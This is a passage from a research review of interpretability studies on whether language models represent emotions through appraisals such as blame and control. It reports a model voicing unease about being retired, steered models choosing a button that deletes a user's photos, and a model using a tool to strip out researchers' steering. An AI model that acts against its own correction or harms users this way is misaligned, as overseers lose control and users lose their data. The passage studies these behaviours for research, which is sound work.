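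Sadeghi and Becker constructed a range of vectors between these extremes,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within the groups, and a larger $\lambda$ brings the vector closer to the mean difference. To compare them fairly, they chose strengths at which every vector disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and property, steering worked best closer to the mean difference than probing did. The best probe for truthfulness moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but vectors between the two did better still, though much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

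If appraisals behave like truthfulness, Tak and colleagues' vectors may have underestimated the influence of appraisals, and a weak effect in some layer would not show that the appraisal has no role there. Their positive results at layer 9 still stand. Researchers should judge steering by the model's answers, not by changes in its internal reading of a concept. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts, steering changed that reading, but a judge found almost no difference in the text.

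### Larger models

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the appraisal steering in a larger model. Researchers have found emotion vectors in models as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but finding these vectors does not show whether appraisals produced the emotion.

The closest thing to a replication is *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026), which studies jealousy of someone who has done better than oneself. It covers eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Shou and Guan chose two conditions that psychologists consider important for this kind of jealousy: the other person's superiority, and how much the area of comparison matters to one's self-concept. The second is close to goal relevance. In one story, a reserve baseball player who has dreamed for four years of becoming the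 main pitcher sees a teammate get the position. In the low-relevance version, the player joined the team only for course credit.

For each condition, a language model wrote 200 pairs of short texts that differed only in that condition. Shou and Guan averaged the difference in activations between the two texts in each pair to get a vector for the condition, then removed the overlap between conditions as Tak and colleagues did. As a check, they made a third vector for whether the event happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should not affect jealousy.

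In the middle and late layers, the vectors for superiority and relevance moved the models' jealousy ratings in the expected direction, while the weekday vector had little effect. In Gemma 3 12B, steering worked consistently from layer 23 of 48 onwards, a much wider range than in Tak and colleagues' small Llama. Sadeghi and Becker's results would lead us to expect this wider range, since Shou and Guan used mean differences to build their vectors. But Shou and Guan's study also differs from Tak and colleagues' in its models, stories and emotions, so the choice of vector may not be the reason.

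The evidence is weaker than the range of models suggests. The stories are artificial and follow a template. The correct jealousy scores come from a rule (5 when superiority and relevance are both present, 2 for superiority alone and 1 otherwise), and the steering tests kept only stories for which the model's scores were already close to the rule's. Shou and Guan conclude that models treat superiority as the trigger for jealousy and relevance as a multiplier, but their statistical model adds the two effects and has no term for multiplication. To support the claim, they would need to show that raising relevance increases jealousy mainly when the other person has done better.

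### Which comes first?

Test 3 requires that changing an appraisal changes the emotion in the predicted way, and that the model computes the appraisal before the emotion. Tak and colleagues' steering meets the first requirement in one small model, and Shou and Guan's meets it for one emotion in larger models. There is very little evidence on whether models compute the appraisal first.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes for emotions and for appraisals both level off around layer 10, so neither visibly comes first. This might be because the researchers probed appraisals only at the last token. If the model infers who was to blame while processing the story, that information would be present at earlier tokens, such as "colleague" in a story about a deleted report, before attention carries it to the last token. Appraisal and emotion could then reach the last token together even if one had produced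 the other. Probing the words of the story at each layer would show whether this happens.

Tak and colleagues found that steering with appraisal vectors affected the model's answer in layers 9 to 11 but had little effect later. Steering with emotion vectors became effective after layer 9 and remained so. These results hint that the model uses appraisals to choose an emotion in the middle layers and then relies on the emotion alone.

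A less interesting explanation for the pattern is that steering may add the emotion directly. The unique effect vector for other-agency excludes the other appraisals, but nothing in the method excludes emotions. In the earlier two-number example, suppose the model's anger vector is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, unpleasant and directed at someone else. Steering along $(0, 1)$ with a strength of 2 raises the anger reading by 1.6, so the model would answer "anger" more often even if it never used agency to infer an emotion. This would also explain why steering stops working in the late layers, where the appraisal and emotion vectors are nearly at right angles and adding one no longer adds the other. Shou and Guan's vectors have the same weakness, because they removed the overlap with the weekday vector but not with the jealousy vector, and a story in which a rival succeeds where the narrator fails already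 suggests jealousy.

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may merely be correlated with emotions in the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals instead.

Researchers could separate these possibilities with existing methods. One experiment would remove the emotion vectors from the agency vector before steering with it. If guilt still turned into anger, the model must be using agency to infer the emotion. Another experiment would steer with the anger vector and check whether the agency reading rises in later layers. If it did, and the agency vector no longer affected emotion after the emotion vectors were removed from it, the model would be deriving blame from anger.

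Steering also shows only what a model does when someone adds information, and a model may respond to an added signal that it doesn't normally use. A complementary test is to delete agency from the activations and see whether the model starts to confuse anger with guilt while still recognising sadness. Shou and Guan did something similar in Gemma 3 12B. Deleting either of the two conditions lowered the predicted jealousy, though the overlap with jealousy itself also affects this result. For larger models and a wider range of emotions, the best evidence still comes from Sun and colleagues, but they supplied appraisal reasoning as text alongside each story, which leaves open how a model gets from that reasoning to the emotion.

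## Do emotion vectors carry more than pleasantness and intensity?

Emotion vectors carry a good deal more than pleasantness and intensity, but researchers don't yet know whether appraisals make up the rest. The most closely studied vectors come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Their two main axes roughly match people's ratings of pleasantness and intensity. That result fits appraisal theory and its rivals equally well.

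### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, with a character experiencing that emotion. They ran the resulting 205,200 stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

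Let $\mu_e$ be the average activation over the stories about emotion $e$, and $\mu$ the average over all the emotions. Subtracting $\mu$ from $\mu_e$ removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction. The difference can still pick up features that have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral text through the model, found the main directions in which its activations varied, and removed enough of them to cover half of that variation:

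$$v_e=(I-UU^{\top})(\mu_e-\mu),$$

where the columns of $U$ are the neutral directions. Tak and colleagues used the same kind of projection to separate one appraisal from another.

The averaging limits what these vectors can show about appraisal. A fear vector keeps what 1,200 frightening stories share and discards how they differ, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes fear of a mugger from fear of a storm. If most anger stories include someone at fault, the anger vector will include blame, along with anything else those stories have in common.

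### One digit in a message about Tylenol

Sofroniew and colleagues checked the vectors in several ways. Adding the vector for "desperate" directly to the model's output made tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. In a large collection of unrelated documents, the passages that activated a vector most strongly generally illustrated the matching emotion. The vectors also responded to messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning.

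The most informative check changes a single digit in a user's message. The user says that they feel great, that they have just taken 1,000 mg of Tylenol and that all their pain is gone, then asks for help getting more. The second version changes the dose to 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. The early layers show no systematic difference between the two versions at the changed digit, but in later layers the "terrified" vector becomes more active for the larger dose, especially at the last token before the Assistant replies. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector cannot simply be reflecting the emotion the user expresses.

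To respond this way, the model has to relate the dose to the user's safety, which is close to what Lazarus meant by appraisal as opposed to knowledge. But the experiment doesn't show which evaluations the model makes. A general shift towards unpleasant, agitated states would also raise the activation of the "terrified" vector. Comparing it with the "angry" vector would help distinguish these explanations, because an accidental overdose is dangerous but gives nobody a reason to be angry.

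### Two familiar axes

Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the emotion vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ next most, and so on. The first component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and runs from serene, reflective states to angry and playful ones.

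A 1977 study had collected human ratings for 45 of the emotions. For these, position on the first component correlated with rated pleasantness at .81, and position on the second with rated arousal at .66. The arrangement therefore resembles Russell's circumplex.

The researchers did not find this surprising. They thought a simple embedding model, applied to the stories or even just the emotion words, might show a similar structure. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before any layer has run, so it is the same in every context.

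In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) tested this on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without Assistant training. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories to the same design, then built emotion vectors twice, once from the activations at two-thirds depth and once from the embeddings alone. The first component correlated with human valence ratings at .48 with the embeddings and .72 with the activations. The embedding-based vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of .96. The correlation for arousal was much lower with the embeddings, at .18, than with the activations, at .67.

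Much of the valence axis therefore comes from which words the stories contain. The arousal axis depends more on what the model's layers compute, but that isn't evidence of appraisal either.

### Valence replicates better than arousal

Several groups have looked for the same axes in other models. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extended the replication to six Gemma 2 models, covering three sizes with and without Assistant training. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller models and compared stories written by each. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) covered fewer emotions in three models with Assistant training.

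| Study | Model | Valence and first component | Arousal and second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .81 | .66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | .72 | .67 |
| Hollowell | Five other Gemma 2 models | .71 to .78 | .36 to .58 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B | .72 or .76 | .17 or .45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | .79 or .83 | .21 or .41 |

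For each of the last two models, the first value is the highest correlation in any layer with stories written by Apertus, and the second is the highest with stories written by Gemma. Using Gemma's stories instead of Apertus's barely changed the correlation for valence but at least doubled it for arousal. The researchers suspect this is because Gemma's stories vary more in intensity.

Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, even though the correlation of .67 was almost identical to the original, because the match appeared only in later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. These conditions also explain most of an apparent disagreement with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, where the first component matched valence at up to .89 but no single component matched arousal above .54. When Hollowell reran the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation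 for arousal fell to .43. A regression using several components recovered arousal well in both studies (.87 and .89), so the models contain information about arousal even though it does not always line up with one component.

The results also depend on the layer. In the smallest base Gemma 2, the correlation for arousal was .50 at layer 17 and .66 at layer 18. In Gemma 4 E4B, van der Ben and colleagues found that the match between valence and the first component peaked early and, with one set of stories, fell almost to zero two layers later. In Apertus, the match appeared only in the second half of the network. The overall arrangement of the emotions in Gemma 4 changed much less than this match did, so the model probably still had the information about valence, but valence was no longer the largest difference among the vectors.

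Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that process both images and text, using stories, photographs of faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes. Valence was again more consistent than arousal. The relations among the emotions varied more between sources than between models, with median similarities of .66 and .95 respectively. Fear was closer to anger in one of the two collections of photographs than in the other sources, so the measured distance between the two emotions depends on the source material.

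Vectors for the same emotion derived from text and from images pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of .15 to .31, but steering with either kind changed the emotion that models perceived in faces to a similar degree. A photograph of an angry face doesn't usually show what happened or who was to blame, so a vector can apparently make a model perceive anger without supplying information about what caused it.

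### Why anger and fear are the test case

Appraisal theorists and supporters of the circumplex model both expect a valence axis, and appraisals of effort or urgency could also produce an arousal axis. Finding these two axes is therefore only weak evidence for one theory over the other.

Emotions that are similar in pleasantness and intensity but differ in their appraisals, such as anger and fear, are more useful for testing this. In Yeo and Ong's meta-analysis, anger and fear differed most clearly in agency, since angry people tend to blame someone else. They differed less clearly in control and certainty, which were both lower in fear.

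Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly distinguishes anger from fear. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted its emotion vectors into ten groups, anger fell into one with hostility and frustration, and fear into another. But a theorist of basic emotions would also expect anger and fear to have separate representations, so the separation supports appraisal theory in particular only if agency, certainty and control account for it.

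The first two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained, and appraisals could account for much of it. Those two components may also contain some appraisal information. The first correlates with valence at .81, so about a third of its variance is unrelated to valence, and over half of the second's variance is unrelated to arousal. In Hollowell's replication, the words at the unpleasant end of the first component are "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened", rather than words for misery. The words at the activated end of the second are "playful", "outraged" and "indignant". The first component might therefore reflect threat or lack of control as well as displeasure, and the second might partly reflect a readiness to engage with other people. If so, discarding both components would also discard this information.

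A better method is to remove what human ratings of valence and arousal can predict. If $V_e$ and $A_e$ are people's ratings for emotion $e$, a researcher would first fit

$$v_e=b_0+b_VV_e+b_AA_e+r_e.$$

Anger and fear have similar ratings, so the formula predicts similar vectors for them, and most of what distinguishes them ends up in the remainder $r_e$. The researcher would then try to predict that remainder from people's appraisal ratings $a_e$:

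$$r_e=Ca_e+\varepsilon_e,$$

where $C$ contains one direction for each appraisal dimension and $\varepsilon_e$ is the error. The researcher would fit $C$ on most of the emotions and test it on the others.

The test needs to include other emotions, because anger and fear differ in many ways, any of which could explain the distance between their vectors. If agency organises the space, the direction that separates anger from fear should also help to separate resentment from worry. It should help little if each emotion is a category of its own. Yeo and Ong's figures could supply appraisal ratings for many of the emotions.

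No published study appears to have run this test on a language model's activations. The closest is *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026), which used GloVe, a set of word embeddings derived from how often words occur near one another. Plisiecki used labelled Reddit comments to find a direction for each of 27 emotions, then compared these directions with axes for valence, arousal and dominance. Dominance is how much power or control a word suggests, so it is related to coping potential. At first, dominance added almost no information beyond valence, because the two correlated at .96. But after Plisiecki removed valence, anger, annoyance and disgust scored higher on dominance than fear and nervousness.

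Appraisal theory predicts this pattern for control, but GloVe cannot evaluate an event because it only assigns each word a fixed list of numbers. A language model could therefore pass the test because it learned the usual associations of emotion words. There would be evidence of more than that only if appraisals predicted the remainder better for vectors from the model's later layers than for vectors built from its embeddings.

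The models' answers in *Too Categorical to be Human* also suggest that agency matters, since responsibility separated their ratings more than anything except pleasantness. But the questionnaire had several questions about responsibility and none directly about arousal, so an agency axis in a model's answers is compatible with an arousal axis in its activations.

### What else do the vectors contain?

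The part of the vectors beyond valence and arousal is not just noise. Hollowell measured how many directions the emotions effectively occupy with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. If all the variance lay along one component the ratio would be 1, and if two components shared it equally the ratio would be 2. It rose from 6.9 in the smallest base Gemma 2 to 8.4 in the largest, while the first component's share of the variance fell from 31.6% to 26.7%. That component matched valence about equally well at every size, so the larger models seem to have added other distinctions. Hollowell did not identify what they were.

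Different models also share much of this additional structure. Hollowell fitted a rotation and rescaling from one model's vectors to another's using four-fifths of the emotions, then used it to predict the vectors for the rest. Across all 15 pairs of models, only one of 2,565 predictions was closer to a wrong emotion than to the right one. The typical prediction remained correct until Hollowell reduced the vectors to fewer than ten components, so two axes would not have been enough. But comparing only which words the stories contained, with different topics for each side, still identified 88% of the emotions. The vectors may therefore match because the stories used the same vocabulary, rather than because the models evaluate events in the same way.

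In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found far more dimensions, with a participation ratio of about 17 in Gemma 2 9B. They used Reddit comments that the model had labelled correctly, and treated two emotions as far apart if a classifier could easily distinguish their activations. The emotions formed a V, with neutral at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other, as in some psychological maps of valence and arousal.

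The high ratio probably comes from how they measured the distance between emotions. The classifiers were over 90% accurate on average, so most pairs of emotions came out almost equally far apart. Any 20 points that are all the same distance from one another spread equally across 19 dimensions, whatever they represent, so a ratio of 17 is close to the maximum for 20 emotions. Choi and Weber also attribute much of the spread to noise and to variation unrelated to the task, so their result shouldn't count as evidence for 17 meaningful distinctions.

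Of these studies, only *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports something like an appraisal among the leading components. The researchers analysed Llama 3.1 8B's activations on neutral sentences that had been rewritten to express different emotions. They interpret the first component as valence, the second as dominance or perceived control, the third as a tendency to approach or avoid, and the fourth as arousal. This contradicts Sofroniew and colleagues, whose second component was arousal.

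The studies used different models and materials, but the labels for the components are also uncertain. Reichman and colleagues chose theirs from the order of a few emotions on each component, without comparing the positions with human ratings. Their second component has fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, an order that valence could explain almost as well as control. Their third component puts anger with fear on the avoidance side, although angry people often confront whoever has offended them. Hollowell suggests that the third component in Gemma, which accounts for 11.6% of the variance, may represent dominance, but did not test this.

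### Emotion circuits

An emotion vector describes a pattern in a model's activations but not which parts of the model produce it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for those parts in Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and instructed the model to respond to each resulting event six times, once for each of six emotions. For each event, they subtracted the average activations over the six responses, which removed the event's content and left the differences between emotions.

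They then measured how much each neuron and attention head contributed to the emotion vector in its layer. A few accounted for most of the effect. Deleting the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion in the model's activations, while deleting up to 128 made little further difference. Attention heads showed the same pattern. The researchers combined the most influential components across layers into what they call emotion circuits. By adjusting these circuits, they got the model to express the chosen emotion in 99.65% of new cases without instructing it to, compared with 91.22% when they steered with the vectors alone.

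In the middle layers, the activations for anger were close to those for disgust, and those for fear were close to those for sadness. Fear usually involves more arousal than sadness, but people tend to feel little control in both, which could explain why their activations were close. However, the researchers judged closeness from a two-dimensional plot, and other similarities in how people express fear and sadness could also produce this result.

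The experiment also bypasses appraisal, because the instruction specifies which emotion to express and the model doesn't have to infer it from the event. Wang and colleagues found components that turn a specified emotion into words, which is consistent with any theory of where the emotion came from. To look for appraisals, researchers would have to use stories that don't specify an emotion, trace the circuit backwards, and test whether information about blame or control feeds into it.

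### Whose emotion, and for how long?

Appraisal theory ties each emotion to somebody's concerns, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current words and the ones likely to come next, regardless of which character has it.

In one experiment, researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's, such as a complaint about a useless answer. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply (r = .11). Activity at the colon predicted the reply's emotional tone better (r = .87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = .59).

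The vectors can still carry an emotion over from earlier text. The "happy" vector is less active in later layers when a user describes an anniversary party after saying that their marriage has been "really hard" lately than when they give the same description after saying that things have been "really good". When a text describes one person as calm and another as upset, a later "her" reactivates the vector for the emotion of the person it refers to.

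In conversations, the researchers found two sets of representations, one for the emotion of whoever is speaking and one for the emotion of the other participant. The two sets arrange the emotions in a similar way but point in almost unrelated directions. The speaker's emotion has nearly the same representation whether the speaker is the user or the Assistant, and the same pattern appears when the participants are called "Person 1" and "Person 2". The vectors also respond when the Assistant runs into difficulties, and steering with them changes its behavior, but the model uses the same representations for other characters.

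The researchers also searched for a lasting emotional state that would be readable at every token, even when the emotion wasn't affecting the words. They generated dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion and 76% when the character hid it. Accuracy dropped to 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic, still well above the 7% expected from guessing.

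But the classifier's directions were barely active on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated them most strongly had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues. Their search covered only states that a linear probe can read. A lasting state could take a more complicated form, or the model could reconstruct it when needed by attending to earlier tokens.

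## Do models appraise what happens to them?

No study has yet shown that a model appraises its own situation, as test 4 requires. Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors respond when the Assistant runs into trouble, and a direction found in 25 open models responds to abuse of the model but not to a user's suffering. But that direction responds about as strongly when the abuse is aimed at any other character who is about to speak. This suggests that models treat the Assistant much as they treat other characters.

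### Whose goals?

An appraisal depends on whose goals are at stake. If a chatbot repeatedly fails to recover the user's deleted report, the failures obstruct the user's goal and might suit the colleague who deleted it. They also obstruct the Assistant's goal, if it aims to complete the request. Or the model may have no goals and only calculate which token is likely to come next.

Models' choices provide some evidence that the Assistant has goals. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, then estimated from these choices how much each model favoured each task. A linear probe predicted these values for new tasks, with correlations of .87 for Gemma 3 27B and .94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. When they added the probe's vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from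 those for the other's, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) makes a theoretical argument that a model has limited computation to spend on a task, so a signal that things are going badly could help it use its effort efficiently.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the main evidence that models don't appraise what happens to them. Seven models ranked outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, very consistently. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges who did not know the outcomes compared pairs of entries. They preferred the entry written for the model's higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable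 from chance. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work.

So a model can consistently prefer an outcome without working harder for it. But these outcomes had little to do with the tasks. A model could be indifferent to a sponsor's donation and still direct its behaviour towards getting a program to run. Test 4 requires only that kind of goal, and a chatbot that keeps revising a program until it works behaves as if it has one. It is still unclear whether the chatbot represents its failures as bad relative to that goal.

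### Three transcripts

Sofroniew and colleagues measured their emotion vectors on transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios. For each vector, they then read the fifty transcripts where it was most active on the Assistant's words. Three of their examples resemble appraisals.

In the first case, a user asks about the payment terms in an attached contract, but there is no attachment. The "surprised" vector is barely active on the user's message and rises sharply at phrases such as "There's no file" in the Assistant's reasoning. This resembles an appraisal of novelty, because the Assistant had reason to expect a file.

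The second comes from a long programming session. When the Assistant notes that it has used 501,000 tokens and still has tasks to finish, the "desperate" vector becomes more active and the "happy" vector less active. This resembles an appraisal that a goal is obstructed and coping potential is low, since the Assistant is running out of tokens to finish the work.

In the third case, a user wants to increase engagement among young, lower-income players who spend heavily on a game's chance-based features. The "angry" vector stays active while the Assistant lists the harms this could do, and becomes less active once the Assistant refuses and offers other help. This pattern resembles an appraisal that someone else is violating a norm.

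These labels are an interpretation. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion vectors, not appraisals, so we don't know whether the model represented novelty, coping potential or norms at those points. They also chose the examples from the transcripts with the highest activations.

The user probably doesn't feel the emotion in any of the three cases. The first user believes the contract is attached, the second may not know how many tokens remain, and the third wants the gambling features. But the vectors could be responding to the wording. "There's no file" is something a surprised person might write, and a list of ways to exploit vulnerable people could activate an anger vector whoever wrote it.

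A better test would keep the wording the same but change its implications for the task. For example, researchers could set the token limit at 510,000 in one version and 5 million in another, then compare the model's activations at the statement that it has used 501,000 tokens. If the "desperate" vector rose only in the first version, the model would be relating the number to the work it had left.

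A maze experiment comes closer to testing this. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to move around a grid of emoji, rewarding it for reaching one emoji and penalising it for reaching another. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that the vectors from rewarded and penalised runs aligned with positive and negative emotion concepts, tracked whether the model was achieving its goal, and affected whether it backtracked. This is evidence that a model can represent goal congruence, in this case whether events are good or bad relative to what its training rewarded. It does not show that the model also evaluates agency, coping potential or norms.

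### What Claude prefers

If emotion vectors contribute to how Claude evaluates its options, they should affect its choices. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every pair, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, where a higher score means a stronger preference. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

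The researchers then asked how the Assistant would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing it. The activity of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at .71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −.74. They also steered the model on the words for half of the activities while it made its choices. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. In chess, a player rated 212 points above an opponent is expected to score about 77%, and one rated 303 points below about 15%. Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference strongly predicted how much steering with it raised or lowered the scores (r = .85).

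Emotion vectors therefore influence which activities the model says it prefers. This supports a link between valence and choice, but rival theories of emotion also predict that link, so the result doesn't support appraisal in particular. The choices were hypothetical, and Zhou and Ackerman's results show that such preferences need not affect how well a model works.

Most of these preferences were already present before Assistant training. The pretrained version of Claude ranked the activities similarly, but the finished model ranked misaligned and unsafe activities lower.

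### What Assistant training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured how Assistant training changed the vectors' activity just before the model replied to neutral and emotionally difficult questions. Training made vectors for subdued states such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" more active. It made vectors for expressive states less active, both pleasant ones such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" and unpleasant ones such as "spiteful".

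One question was how Claude felt about the possibility that Anthropic would retire it. The pretrained model wrote that it would accept the decision. The finished model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence" if it had something like continuous experience. Its "brooding" vector was also much more active than the pretrained model's.

A general change in the tone of the Assistant's replies would explain this more simply than the finished model appraising its situation as worse. Training changed the vectors in nearly the same way for neutral questions as for difficult ones (r = .90), although the changes for neutral questions were somewhat smaller. If the model had learned to see retirement as a threat, the change would probably be specific to questions like the one about retirement. A change in tone also fits the finding that the differences were largest in the later layers,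 which reflect the reply the model is about to give.

### The Pain Axis

Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotion vectors specific to the Assistant. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes harm to the model from harm to others. They defined pain broadly to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure.

They wrote 200 sentences, half about pain and half about other things, including fear, anger, bad events and harmless bodily sensations. From these they extracted a pain direction in each of 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had extracted emotion vectors. In tests on sentences not used for the extraction, a sentence about pain scored higher than one about something else 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

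The researchers then measured this direction in 420 short conversations, just before the model replied. In some, the user insulted the model, repeatedly rejected its work or threatened to shut it down. In others, the user was grieving, ill or in crisis. The table shows average scores across the 25 models, in standard deviations above or below each model's average.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
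|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +.43 | +.16 | +.23 | +.01 |
| The user's suffering | −.60 | +.38 | +.29 | +.30 |
| Neutral | −.35 | −.74 | −.79 | −.32 |

In all 25 models, the pain score was higher for harm aimed at the model than for the user's suffering. Scores on the other three directions were, on average, higher for the user's suffering. Shutdown threats scored higher on fear (+.70) than on pain (+.23), while attempts to make the model doubt what it knew scored highest on pain (+.85). This resembles Arnold's distinction between something bad that is already present and something bad that may happen.

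Abusive users say "you" and suffering users say "I", so the researchers tested whether this difference in wording explained the result. Kind messages addressed to the model scored only −.03. When the researchers rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the pain score fell from +.58 to +.12. The direction therefore depends partly on who the target is.

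The pattern may not hold throughout a model. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found support for it in some early and middle layers of the models tested, but the results from the late layers contradicted it.

### The relief button

If this direction works like pain, a model steered with it should try to end the steering. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models not to automatically deny having feelings, then gave them a choice between two buttons. In the main tests, one button was described as relieving the model's pain, often while making someone else worse off, and the other usually did nothing. Pressing the relief button ended the steering in half of the pain trials and had no effect in the other half, which served as a control.

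The results initially look like relief-seeking. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter model never chose a button that relieved its pain but deleted the user's poems and photos of their children. Its first choice was this button 55% of the time when steered with the pain direction, and 15% of the time when steered with random vectors. After pressing the button, the model pressed it again 24% of the time if it had worked and 94% of the time if it had not.

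Further controls ruled out this interpretation:

- The gap between working and fake buttons was almost as large with random vectors (52 percentage points) as with the pain direction (58).
- The model chose to delete the photos more often, 75% of the time, when the button did not promise relief.
- When relief cost nothing, the steered model chose it less often than the unsteered one did (56% against 86%).
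- When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts.

Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm, and that its choices do not depend on whether they bring relief. Without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 choices after abusive conversations, even though such conversations activate the pain direction. These results are evidence that models register mistreatment, but not that they act to end the resulting state.

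Berg and Kaiser got a different result with a more general unpleasant direction. They gave OLMo 2 32B a tool that could remove whatever steering they had applied, without telling it what the steering did. With steering at full strength, the model removed unpleasant steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for pleasant steering. This looks more like aversion, although the evidence comes from one model in an artificially induced state.

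Asking models about their internal states does not reveal much. When Ferrara steered Qwen 2.5 32B with the pain direction and asked what had changed, the model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a linear probe could distinguish pain from sadness in the model's activations almost perfectly.

### Self-appraisal or prediction?

A model could produce many of these results by predicting how a character in its position would react. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a theory of this kind, the persona selection model, in which the Assistant is one of many characters a model has learned to simulate. The study found that training a model on stories about human characters could change the Assistant's behaviour. For example, if helpful characters in the stories talked about crows in certain situations, the Assistant learned to do so too.

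Results from the pain direction fit this explanation. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles so that the assistant abused the user, and measured the direction just before the user replied, harm scored +.46, almost the same as before. They also gave the abused speaker nine identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot, and harm scored between +.57 and +.60 for all of them, though they caution that the models may not have fully adopted the identities. But when they presented each message as a line between two characters in a book, the gap between harm and suffering shrank to about a fifth of its usual size. The direction therefore seems to track harm to whoever is about to speak.

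Berg and Kaiser tested the distinction between self and other more directly. They had models read descriptions of visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They applied pleasant or unpleasant steering while a model read about one of the places, then switched the steering off and asked the model which place it would choose. Most of the seven models favoured places associated with pleasant steering, even though the text was the same in every condition.

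In three models, the effect of steering was about the same size whether the visitor was the model or someone called Maya. Steering also changed predictions about Sam, who had visited neither place, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. The models therefore seem to have evaluated the places rather than what happened to the models in particular. When the model and Maya both visited, the model's choice depended somewhat more on its own visits, and its prediction of Maya's choice depended more on hers. One would expect this if the model treats itself as one visitor among several.

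The preference vector's scores also depend on which character the model is playing. In the study by Gilg and colleagues, harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones when Gemma played the Assistant, but lower when it played an evil character.

A model may still keep some of the Assistant's outlook when it plays other characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that features which produce the Assistant's typical traits were active, on average, in 82% of samples from the Assistant and 57% of samples in which the model played someone else.

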